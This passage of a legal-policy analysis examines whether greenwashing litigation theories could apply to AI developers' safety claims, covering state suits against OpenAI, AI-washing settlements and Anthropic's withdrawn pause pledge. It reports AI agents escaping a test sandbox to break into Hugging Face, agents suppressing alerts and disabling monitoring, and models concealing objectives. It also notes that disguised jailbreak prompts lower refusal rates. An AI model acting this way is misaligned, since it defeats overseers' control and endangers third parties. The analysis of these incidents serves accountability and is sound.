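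Florida also alleges that OpenAI broke a pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. It alleges that the team received only 1–2%, mostly on OpenAI's oldest machines, before the company dissolved it. The two percentages may be shares of different totals. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If a company pledges 20% of its 100 chips and later owns 1,000, it can keep its promise by giving the team 20 chips, which is only 2% of the new total. To show that OpenAI broke the pledge, Florida would have to establish how much computing power the company had in July 2023 and how much of it the team received.

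Some of the allegations under the deception count are about AI washing. Florida objects to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It argues that the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. That omission becomes a safety issue when people use the chatbot for medical questions, since someone who trusts it too much may not see a doctor.

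The fraud count is harder to prove than the consumer-law count. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Proving that OpenAI should have known is enough for a penalty under the consumer statute, but common-law fraud in Florida generally requires the speaker to have known that the statement was false. Florida brought the fraud count against OpenAI alone, although it named Altman in the other nine counts.

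#### The request for an injunction

Florida asked the court on 28 September 2026 for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the motion as an attempt by Attorney General Uthmeier to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. He argues that the company has admitted it can't regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026).

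Those orders would go far beyond correcting misleading statements. If a court found "safe by default" misleading, it could tell OpenAI to withdraw or explain the phrase, as the Paris court did with TotalEnergies. That finding alone would hardly justify stopping the development of new models, so Florida needs its claims about conduct to support such an order. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the September motion as the latest event in the case and records no ruling.

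### California v OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within weeks, state officials warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated consumer-protection and other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he demanded information from the company (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

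Bonta sued on 16 November. In California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he relies on two laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A claim under it can rest on statements, on conduct or on both.
- The law of public nuisance lets the state ask a court to stop a danger to the community. This claim rests on conduct, namely that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

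The case therefore doesn't depend only on what OpenAI told people. If a judge decided the assurances were too vague to mislead anyone, the state could still argue that the testing itself was unfair or a nuisance. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law lets a claimant treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under that law.

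#### The statements California challenges

Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and test environments (sandboxes) secure enough to keep the models from escaping and doing damage. The state calls these statements misleading. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

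The sandbox claim is easier to attack than the monitoring claim. If OpenAI told people that its sandboxes could contain the models, the escape is strong evidence that they couldn't. But a company can monitor its agents and still miss something. Active Super similarly had a screening process and still bought shares in PointsBet, and it lost because it had promised a result. To prove the monitoring claim misleading, California may need to show that OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, or that nobody looked at the alerts. The alleged breach of internal policies would help California's case if OpenAI had told the public that it followed them.

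California also objects to what OpenAI disclosed after the attack. According to the complaint, the company recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The gap is embarrassing, but whether it misled anyone depends on how OpenAI presented the 27. Offering them as incidents that other researchers can learn from would leave open the possibility of more. Saying that it had reviewed its tests and found 27 incidents would imply that there were no others, which would be misleading unless the other cases came to light later or OpenAI was using a narrower definition.

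Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. ASIC's cases against Australian fund managers depended heavily on internal records, so the dispute over documents could matter a great deal to the claims about OpenAI's statements.

#### OpenAI's answer and the possible penalties

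OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

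This is a better defence to the claim about conduct than to the claim about statements. If every lab has trouble containing its agents, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But a company that knew about the problem had more reason not to tell customers that its sandboxes were secure. The reports it published afterwards may count in its favour when a judge decides what orders are necessary, but they can't correct what people believed before July.

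The state uses some of OpenAI's later candour against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Publishing such findings gives a company's opponents evidence, so a cautious lawyer has reason to advise publishing less. But keeping quiet would also carry legal risk if the company kept describing its monitoring as robust.

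California wants court orders that would end the alleged practices, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from them. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on how the judge counts violations. The maximum would be $500 million if each defendant were found to have committed one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, but $25,000 if the judge instead counted five misleading statements.

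A defendant in a California state court normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal defence was not yet due in early December.

### Private suits over safety claims

Several people who say that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have sued OpenAI in California, and some have included claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and they can win restitution and an injunction but not damages. They therefore tend to ask for compensation under negligence and product-liability law, and use the Unfair Competition Law to seek changes in how OpenAI does business.

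In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She had reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, took no further action. Doe pleads negligence, design defect, failure to warn and unfair competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her case is mainly about the product and how OpenAI handled her warning, but OpenAI's reply may also be relevant to a claim about statements, because someone who receives such a reply could reasonably expect the company to act on the report.

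The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, also sued OpenAI for both product liability and unfair competition. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had misused the product, that its terms required parental consent for users under 18, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Terms of use may help a company defend against a claim that it failed to warn, but they are a weaker defense against a claim about advertising, since few people read them and the Amsterdam and Australian courts gave little weight to qualifications that were harder to find than the statements they qualified.

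Michael Lines's suit targets OpenAI's assurances more directly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Altman's reply to public criticism from OpenAI's safety researchers, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", and calls it "hollow" because OpenAI allegedly didn't follow through. The reply would be hard to challenge on its own because Altman conceded that the work was unfinished, named no particular measure and gave no date. The suit also includes a more specific allegation, which Florida makes too, that OpenAI squeezed months of GPT-4o testing into a week.

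None of these suits is reported to have produced a decision on whether OpenAI's safety statements were false.

#### A suit that believes the warnings

In November 2026 four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives' own warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". The non-profits say the companies "are not wrong". They argue mainly that it is unfair to keep building such systems without a realistic plan to control them, rather than that the companies exaggerate how safe their models are.

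If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the risk of disaster from AI at one in four, a claimant will find it difficult to argue that the company convinced people there was no risk. Oil companies facing greenwashing claims had rarely given such public warnings. But a general warning doesn't excuse a false statement about a particular safeguard, just as a car maker that admits driving is dangerous can still mislead buyers about its brakes.

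The non-profits ask only for an injunction. They will have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which is hard because they bought nothing. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an association can meet the requirement by spending staff time and other resources to counter the practice it is suing over.

### What AI-washing cases have tested

In April 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests on general-purpose writing had found an accuracy of about 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

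The type of text explains much of the gap. According to the FTC, the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, but Workado promoted the tool for a much wider range of text. The tool may have worked considerably better on student essays. Workado agreed to an order that requires it to notify customers and bars it from advertising the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence. The order did not include a fine.

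Two other settlements, both from 2024, involved claims closer to safety. The FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools and other venues, of exaggerating how well the scanners could find weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

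Investors alleged that GitLab, which makes software for programmers, had overstated what its AI features could do and how much demand they would create. In August 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims, holding that GitLab's statements about its AI capabilities were forward-looking or puffery.

The difference is partly due to wording. Workado gave a figure for what its product could already do, which anyone with enough sample texts could test, but a company's statement that it expects its AI to improve customers' work contains no figure to check. The claimants also faced different rules. The FTC didn't have to prove intent or a loss, whereas GitLab's investors had to overcome the statutory protection for forecasts and meet the strict pleading rules for securities fraud.

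The cases also differ in legal weight. A judge considered the arguments in GitLab, while Workado, Evolv and Pieces all settled, so no court found that their figures were misleading.

An AI developer could easily repeat Workado's mistake with a safety statistic. Suppose it tests a model with 1,000 plainly worded dangerous requests, the model refuses 990, and the developer advertises that the model "refuses 99% of dangerous requests". If outside researchers disguise the same requests as fiction or coding exercises, and the model refuses only 600, the advertised figure is accurate for the developer's test but misleading about the risk from people trying to get around the safeguards. "Refused 99% of plainly worded requests in our tests" would be much easier to defend.

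## Would the greenwashing theories work against AI safety claims?

Until a court rules on an AI developer's safety claims, anyone who expects suits like the one against KLM to succeed against developers has to argue from the climate cases. The argument needs five premises:

1. Safety statements reach customers or investors who act on them.
2. The statements are definite enough to be false, or to need evidence that the developer lacks.
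3. Claimants can get the evidence.
4. Someone entitled to sue can win a remedy that matters to the developer.
5. Suits make safety statements truer, and don't just make them rarer.

A claimant could win even if the last premise were false, but the public would then gain little from the victory.

Three hypothetical companies can be used to test the argument. Firm A says outside experts test every model before release, but they didn't test 5 of its 20. Firm B calls itself "the responsible AI company". Firm C pledges to pause development if a model reaches a danger threshold, and later rewrites the pledge.

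### Who acts on a safety statement

Most people who pay for a chatbot have probably never opened its developer's safety framework. A European court might also treat the framework as a corporate document outside consumer law, as the Paris court did with much of TotalEnergies' publicity.

Rachel Griffin and Barrie Sander discuss this problem in *Contesting Big Tech's AI Greenwashing* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), an article on technology companies' environmental claims about AI. They call company blog posts and sustainability policies a grey area, because anyone can read them but companies write them mainly for experts. They cite the scholar Anna Beckers, who argues that companies often use such documents to shape their reputation and so influence customers, and that consumer law should exempt the documents only if they don't address consumers at all.

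The TotalEnergies ruling supports Beckers only in part, since the court applied consumer law to claims next to a sales offer but not to posts on the group's general social media channels. On that approach, a sentence from a framework would probably fall outside consumer law if it appeared on a policy page, but within it if it appeared on a subscription page. EU consumer law does not protect business customers such as hospitals and law firms, whereas Australia's general ban does.

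It is easier to show that customers care about safety, because some developers say they do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". A developer that competes on safety will struggle to argue that its customers don't consider safety.

Anthropic gave investors the same message when its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture from the stage at Nasdaq just before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, had urged Anthropic to postpone the offering until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine helps oversee the city's pension funds, so he spoke partly as an investor, though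 he is also an elected politician. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports that officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to reconcile its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to sell shares.

Under American securities law, a statement can be material without being the reason an investor bought the shares. A claim therefore wouldn't fail just because many investors may have bought Anthropic's shares for its revenue growth and given little thought to safety.

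### What could prove "safe" false

Carbon dioxide is measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for the safety of an AI model. Anthropic (2026) says its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of them helping someone make a weapon was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

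The burden of proof determines who benefits from this uncertainty. Suppose a developer advertises that its model "poses no serious biological risk" and the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's. Under Dutch law the developer has to prove its claim, so it would probably lose. In Australia a claimant would normally have to show that the claim was misleading, which is harder when the evidence is ambiguous. The claimant's best argument would be that such a confident statement implies the developer had good evidence for it. In the United States, as CEB notes, objective claims about a product need a reasonable basis, whether or not the product involves AI.

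Grades from outside reviewers can partly substitute for a unit of measurement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and moves Meta up from sixth place to fourth. But a grade depends on what the reviewers decide to count, and a judge can't use a scorecard to settle disagreements over that choice. The index's reviewers raised military use of AI as an emerging risk, which other graders might have left out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, thinks Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

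AI safety claims also differ less from carbon claims than they seem to, because the courts that ruled against KLM and the Australian fund managers did not have to define sustainable flying or ethical investing.

Safety frameworks contain similar statements about what a developer does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to choosing outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. It also commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone could prove that a report was late.

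The statements that matter most are harder to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Earlier versions defined each safety level by a list of required controls, which a claimant could have checked much more easily than the strength of an argument.

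### Where the evidence would come from

Developers publish much of the evidence themselves, mainly in system cards, the reports that describe a new model's tests and results. They sometimes publish their failures too. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Such disclosures are useful to a claimant, but the company chooses what to include.

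Employees may know more than outsiders. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance staff and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. A developer with thousands of employees therefore has many potential witnesses, although few may want to risk their careers and equity.

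Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports is limited. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic had to commission a full review only if its risk report covered a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and if the public version left out information important for judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish their criticisms.

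A claimant who needs internal emails usually has to sue first, although state attorneys general can issue subpoenas during an investigation.

Sometimes the developer may not have the evidence either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also warned that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow their intended aims "may decline as a result". Vanguard, by contrast, could easily have compared its bonds with its exclusion list. If a developer can't make an equivalent check, a claimant will do better to argue that its statement was too confident than to try to prove that the model is dangerous.

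### Firm A: "outside experts test every model before release"

Firm A's claim is about its current practice, and it is false for a quarter of the firm's models. A claimant could show this by reading 20 system cards and asking the outside experts which models they had tested.

In the Netherlands, Firm A would have to prove its claim and couldn't, so a foundation would probably win if the claim appeared where Firm A sells subscriptions. Firm A would probably lose in Australia too, and the consumer regulator there could ask for a civil penalty. Firm A couldn't excuse itself by saying it had tried to book testers and found none free, because, like the pension fund Active Super, it promised a result.

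Under American law, the outcome would depend on who sued. A state attorney general would have a good case. A user would normally have to show that the claim influenced her and that she lost money as a result, which she couldn't do if she used the free version. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to prove that Firm A knew about the five models or was reckless. Investors could sue without proving this if the claim appeared in the registration statement for a share offering.

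Firm A's best defence is that the five weren't "models" in the ordinary sense. Suppose four were small updates to models that experts had already tested. A judge might accept that customers wouldn't count those updates, much as the Australian judge accepted that a packaging company isn't a tobacco company. But the claim would still be false if the fifth was a new flagship.

The large developers use more careful language. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says the company has "worked with a variety of independent organizations" on additional testing, and names three. That would be true even if none of the three had tested the newest model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation when the company thinks a release warrants it and such evaluation is available and feasible. Such wording would be much harder to sue over, though it could still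 mislead people if the outside organisations had tested only minor models.

### Firm B: "the responsible AI company"

A Dutch court could apply the reasoning of the KLM ruling here, because customers are likely to read a favourable meaning into "responsible" without Firm B having to state it. But the court would have to extend that reasoning, because the official guidance behind the ruling deals with environmental claims. The EU's new blacklist of generic claims also deals with environmental claims, so a claim about AI safety falls only under the general ban on misleading consumers.

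Where the slogan appears would matter too. Firm B is using it to sell something if it appears beside a "Subscribe now" button, but isn't addressing consumers if it appears on a recruitment page.

The word "the" makes the slogan riskier, since it suggests that rivals are less responsible. Firm B might cite first place in an index such as the Future of Life Institute's. That ranking would support "ranked first for safety in July 2026" better than it would support the slogan, because a company can come first with a mediocre grade. Rankings also go out of date, as when xAI fell from fourth place to seventh from one edition to the next.

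In Australia the slogan alone would probably count as puffery. If Firm B printed it above a list of safeguards, readers might take it as a summary of the list, and any false item on it would then make the slogan misleading too.

American courts would probably be the least receptive, judging by how a federal judge treated GitLab's general statements about its AI. Firm B would face more legal risk if it told investors "we believe we are the most responsible developer" just after its safety staff had told the board that it lagged behind its rivals. Under the *Omnicare* decision, omitting the staff's assessment could make a sincere opinion misleading.

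Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, shows how a careful company can support a vague safety claim with checkable facts. On the cover page, Anthropic calls its legal structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. It then explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public's interests alongside those of its stockholders, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board. The same page discloses that the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, so an investor could not reasonably claim that the trust misled her into thinking the founders had given up control.

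### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Firm C has a real counterpart in Anthropic, although the facts differ. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined "AI Safety Levels" with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models grew faster than its safety procedures.

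On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this unilateral commitment. It gave three main reasons:

- Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible".

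Anthropic also argued that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept some conditional commitments in Version 3.0. It said it would delay development if it had a clear lead in building a highly capable model but couldn't make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. It would also delay if all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures that it had not yet matched. In April it added that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Its other safety goals became public targets, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

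In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted. He also objected that nothing in the new policy required a model to pass a check before release.

The criticism returned on 18 November, just before the share offering, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the law professor Laurence Tribe, along with people who want AI development to go faster. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin,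 2026) reports that the organisers also accused Anthropic of warning about AI systems that improve themselves while presenting such systems to investors as a core advantage, of dropping its unilateral pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The spokesperson who talked to Nolan said that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

"Not a safe AI company" is an opinion, so a court couldn't test it, just as it couldn't test Firm B's slogan. "Quietly" is hard to defend, because Anthropic announced the new policy publicly and explained its reasons. The charge about branding comes closest to a greenwashing claim, but investors could read about both sides of the business in the prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is to build self-improving AI and that it won't slow down on its own. A customer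 who hasn't read the prospectus might have a better argument if she could point to a specific statement that misled her.

### Firm C: a pledge to pause

The result for Firm C depends mainly on when it rewrites the pledge and whether it ever meant it.

| What Firm C did | Netherlands | Australia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrote the pledge before reaching the threshold | Probably lawful if it had explained the pledge and could support it | Lawful if it had reasonable grounds when it made the pledge | Little to sue over |
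| Reached the threshold, carried on, then rewrote the pledge | Misleading while the old pledge stayed up | Misleading once it no longer had grounds for the pledge | Good case for a state; possible penalty under SB 53 |
| Never meant to pause | Misleading from the start | Misleading from the start | Fraud, if the claimant can prove it |

If Firm C rewrites the pledge before reaching the threshold, an Australian court would still ask whether it had reasonable grounds for the pledge when it made it, including the ability to pause. Mowshowitz argues that a developer has to commit itself to keeping that ability. If Firm C owed its computing suppliers $10 billion a year and would run out of money three months into a pause, a judge might well find that it had no reasonable grounds for the pledge, even if its directors sincerely wanted to keep it.

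Customers who signed up because of the old pledge would have a difficult case. The closest American precedent is a privacy case from 2004. The FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with promising not to share customers' data and then applying a looser policy to data it had already collected. Gateway settled. Its customers couldn't take their data back, whereas Firm C's customers can cancel their subscriptions once they learn of the change. A customer who had prepaid for a year would have a stronger case.

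Suppose instead that Firm C reaches the threshold in March, keeps training, and publishes a weaker policy in May. For those two months, it tells the public that it pauses at the threshold when it hasn't paused. The claimant can then challenge a false statement about Firm C's current conduct, without having to ask what the firm expected to happen in the future.

But a developer may decide for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met "if we determine" that its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically sped up progress. If Firm C uses similar wording and never makes the determination, a claimant has to show that Firm C avoided the question in bad faith or ignored an obvious answer. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced its policy, Anthropic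 said that its newest model had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. A court might find it just as hard to decide when Firm C should have stopped.

Other developers also make the decision themselves. OpenAI can itself invoke its escape clause about rivals' releases. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, an internal governance body decides whether the safety case for a dangerous model is good enough for release. A company can easily keep a promise to follow such a procedure even if it makes a bad decision.

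Under EU law, a trader can also mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it has publicly said it is bound by, if the commitment is firm and verifiable. This rule may not apply to Firm C, because a court might not regard one company's own policy as a code. The rule would be most useful for a code that several companies had signed, and it would not cover a developer that calls its targets "nonbinding".

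SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Firm C's pledge might be in a different document. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate framework for complying with such laws and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If Firm C does the same, breaking the pledge might not violate the requirement to follow its framework. The statute's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to the pledge.

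If Firm C never meant to pause, its pledge was false from the first day. The American protection for forecasts wouldn't help Firm C unless it had attached adequate warnings. But its intent would be hard to prove. An email from the chief executive saying "obviously we would never stop" would be powerful evidence, while one saying "I hope we never have to do this" would prove nothing.

### What a court could order

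Griffin and Sander support greenwashing suits against AI companies but warn that even a successful claimant can only change what a company tells consumers, not how it runs its business. A Dutch court could order Firm C to stop advertising a pause, and Firm C could obey while training its model at full speed.

The money may not matter much to a leading AI developer either. It could easily pay even Vanguard's penalty, let alone what KLM and TotalEnergies paid or the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Penalties under state consumer statutes could be far larger if a judge counted each misled user as a separate violation.

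An order that only changes what a company says can still be valuable if people use those statements to decide whom to trust. A hospital could choose another supplier after learning that no outside party had tested Firm A's flagship, and a legislator could stop citing Firm A as proof that voluntary testing works.

### What a share offering changes

A share offering makes the possible damages much larger. In its filing of 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares, including some held by existing stockholders, at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58–64 billion in total. If an important safety statement in the offering documents were false, investors could sue under Section 11 without proving intent. If the shares fell $10 below the offering price because the truth came out, investors who still held all 825 million shares and could trace them to the offering would have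 lost $8.25 billion.

Moving a sentence into a registration statement therefore changes its legal effect. Firm A might face an order and a penalty for saying "outside experts test every model" on its website, but including the same sentence in the registration statement for its initial public offering could expose it to claims from everyone who bought the shares. Firm C's pledge would also become riskier there, because the statutory protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

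Developers respond by disclosing risks at length. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's first public filing dealt with risk factors. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. An investor who read that warning would struggle to claim that the company had guaranteed safety.

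Commentators disagree about how frank the filing was. Nolan said it contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both can be right, because a filing can disclose a risk of extinction while making it sound unlikely.

Warnings also protect a company less once the risk has materialised. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had referred them to its general warnings about privacy and security problems without disclosing a problem it had already found. If Firm A tells investors that its models "could" escape from a test environment when one escaped last month, the warning may itself be misleading.

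A stock market listing does little to help shareholders challenge statements that a developer makes only to its users, and it doesn't help them if a false safety claim never affects the share price. Section 11 compensates for financial loss, and a company can mislead people about a serious danger for years before its shareholders lose money.

### Truer statements or fewer

Companies can avoid greenwashing suits by improving their evidence or by saying less about their climate goals or progress, which is called "greenhushing". In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 large companies and found that about a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets didn't plan to publicise them.

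The survey shows that companies with real targets keep quiet about them, but it doesn't show that lawsuits are the reason. Some may have feared campaigners or customers who dislike climate policy. South Pole sells climate services, so it had an interest in companies talking about their targets. The oil sands producers emptied their website days after Canada changed its law, which is better evidence that legal risk silences companies. But this is only one case, and the producers may have removed bad claims along with good ones.

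Share prices show that investors notice climate litigation. In *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value*, Sato, Gostlow and colleagues examined 108 climate suits filed between 2005 and 2021 against companies listed in the United States and Europe. A new suit or an unfavourable decision reduced a company's value by an average of 0.41% relative to its expected value. For the largest fossil fuel producers, the fall after an unfavourable judgment was 1.5%. Griffin and Sander cite another study that found media accusations of greenwashing also affect share prices.

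For a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.41% fall in share price is a loss of $4.1 billion, far more than any penalty a court has imposed for greenwashing. That suggests suits can matter even when the formal remedy is small. But the 0.41% is an average over a few days and covers all kinds of climate suits, including some that threatened companies' operations. A fall in share price also gives a company as much reason to stop making claims as to make accurate ones.

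The November statement against Anthropic adds nothing to this evidence. Researchers measure such effects by comparing a company's share price before and after an event, and Anthropic had no public share price until the day after the statement appeared.

AI developers have less freedom to stay silent than oil companies, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. They can still promise as little in it as the law allows. Losing that information may matter more for AI than for climate, because outsiders can estimate an oil company's emissions from what it produces but know little about an unreleased model unless the developer tells them.

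Ambitious promises can also change what a developer does. According to Anthropic, its original policy pushed it to build better systems for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. If lawyers had deleted the pause commitment in 2023 for fear of a lawsuit, some of that work might have come later. But if a company drops a promise when it becomes expensive, it has given false comfort to everyone who relied on it.

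Firm C could avoid much of this conflict by stating its conditions from the start, for example, "We will pause at this threshold unless a competitor has already passed it." This promise is less impressive than an unconditional one, but it still gives engineers a reason to have the safeguards ready, and customers can see when it will stop protecting them.
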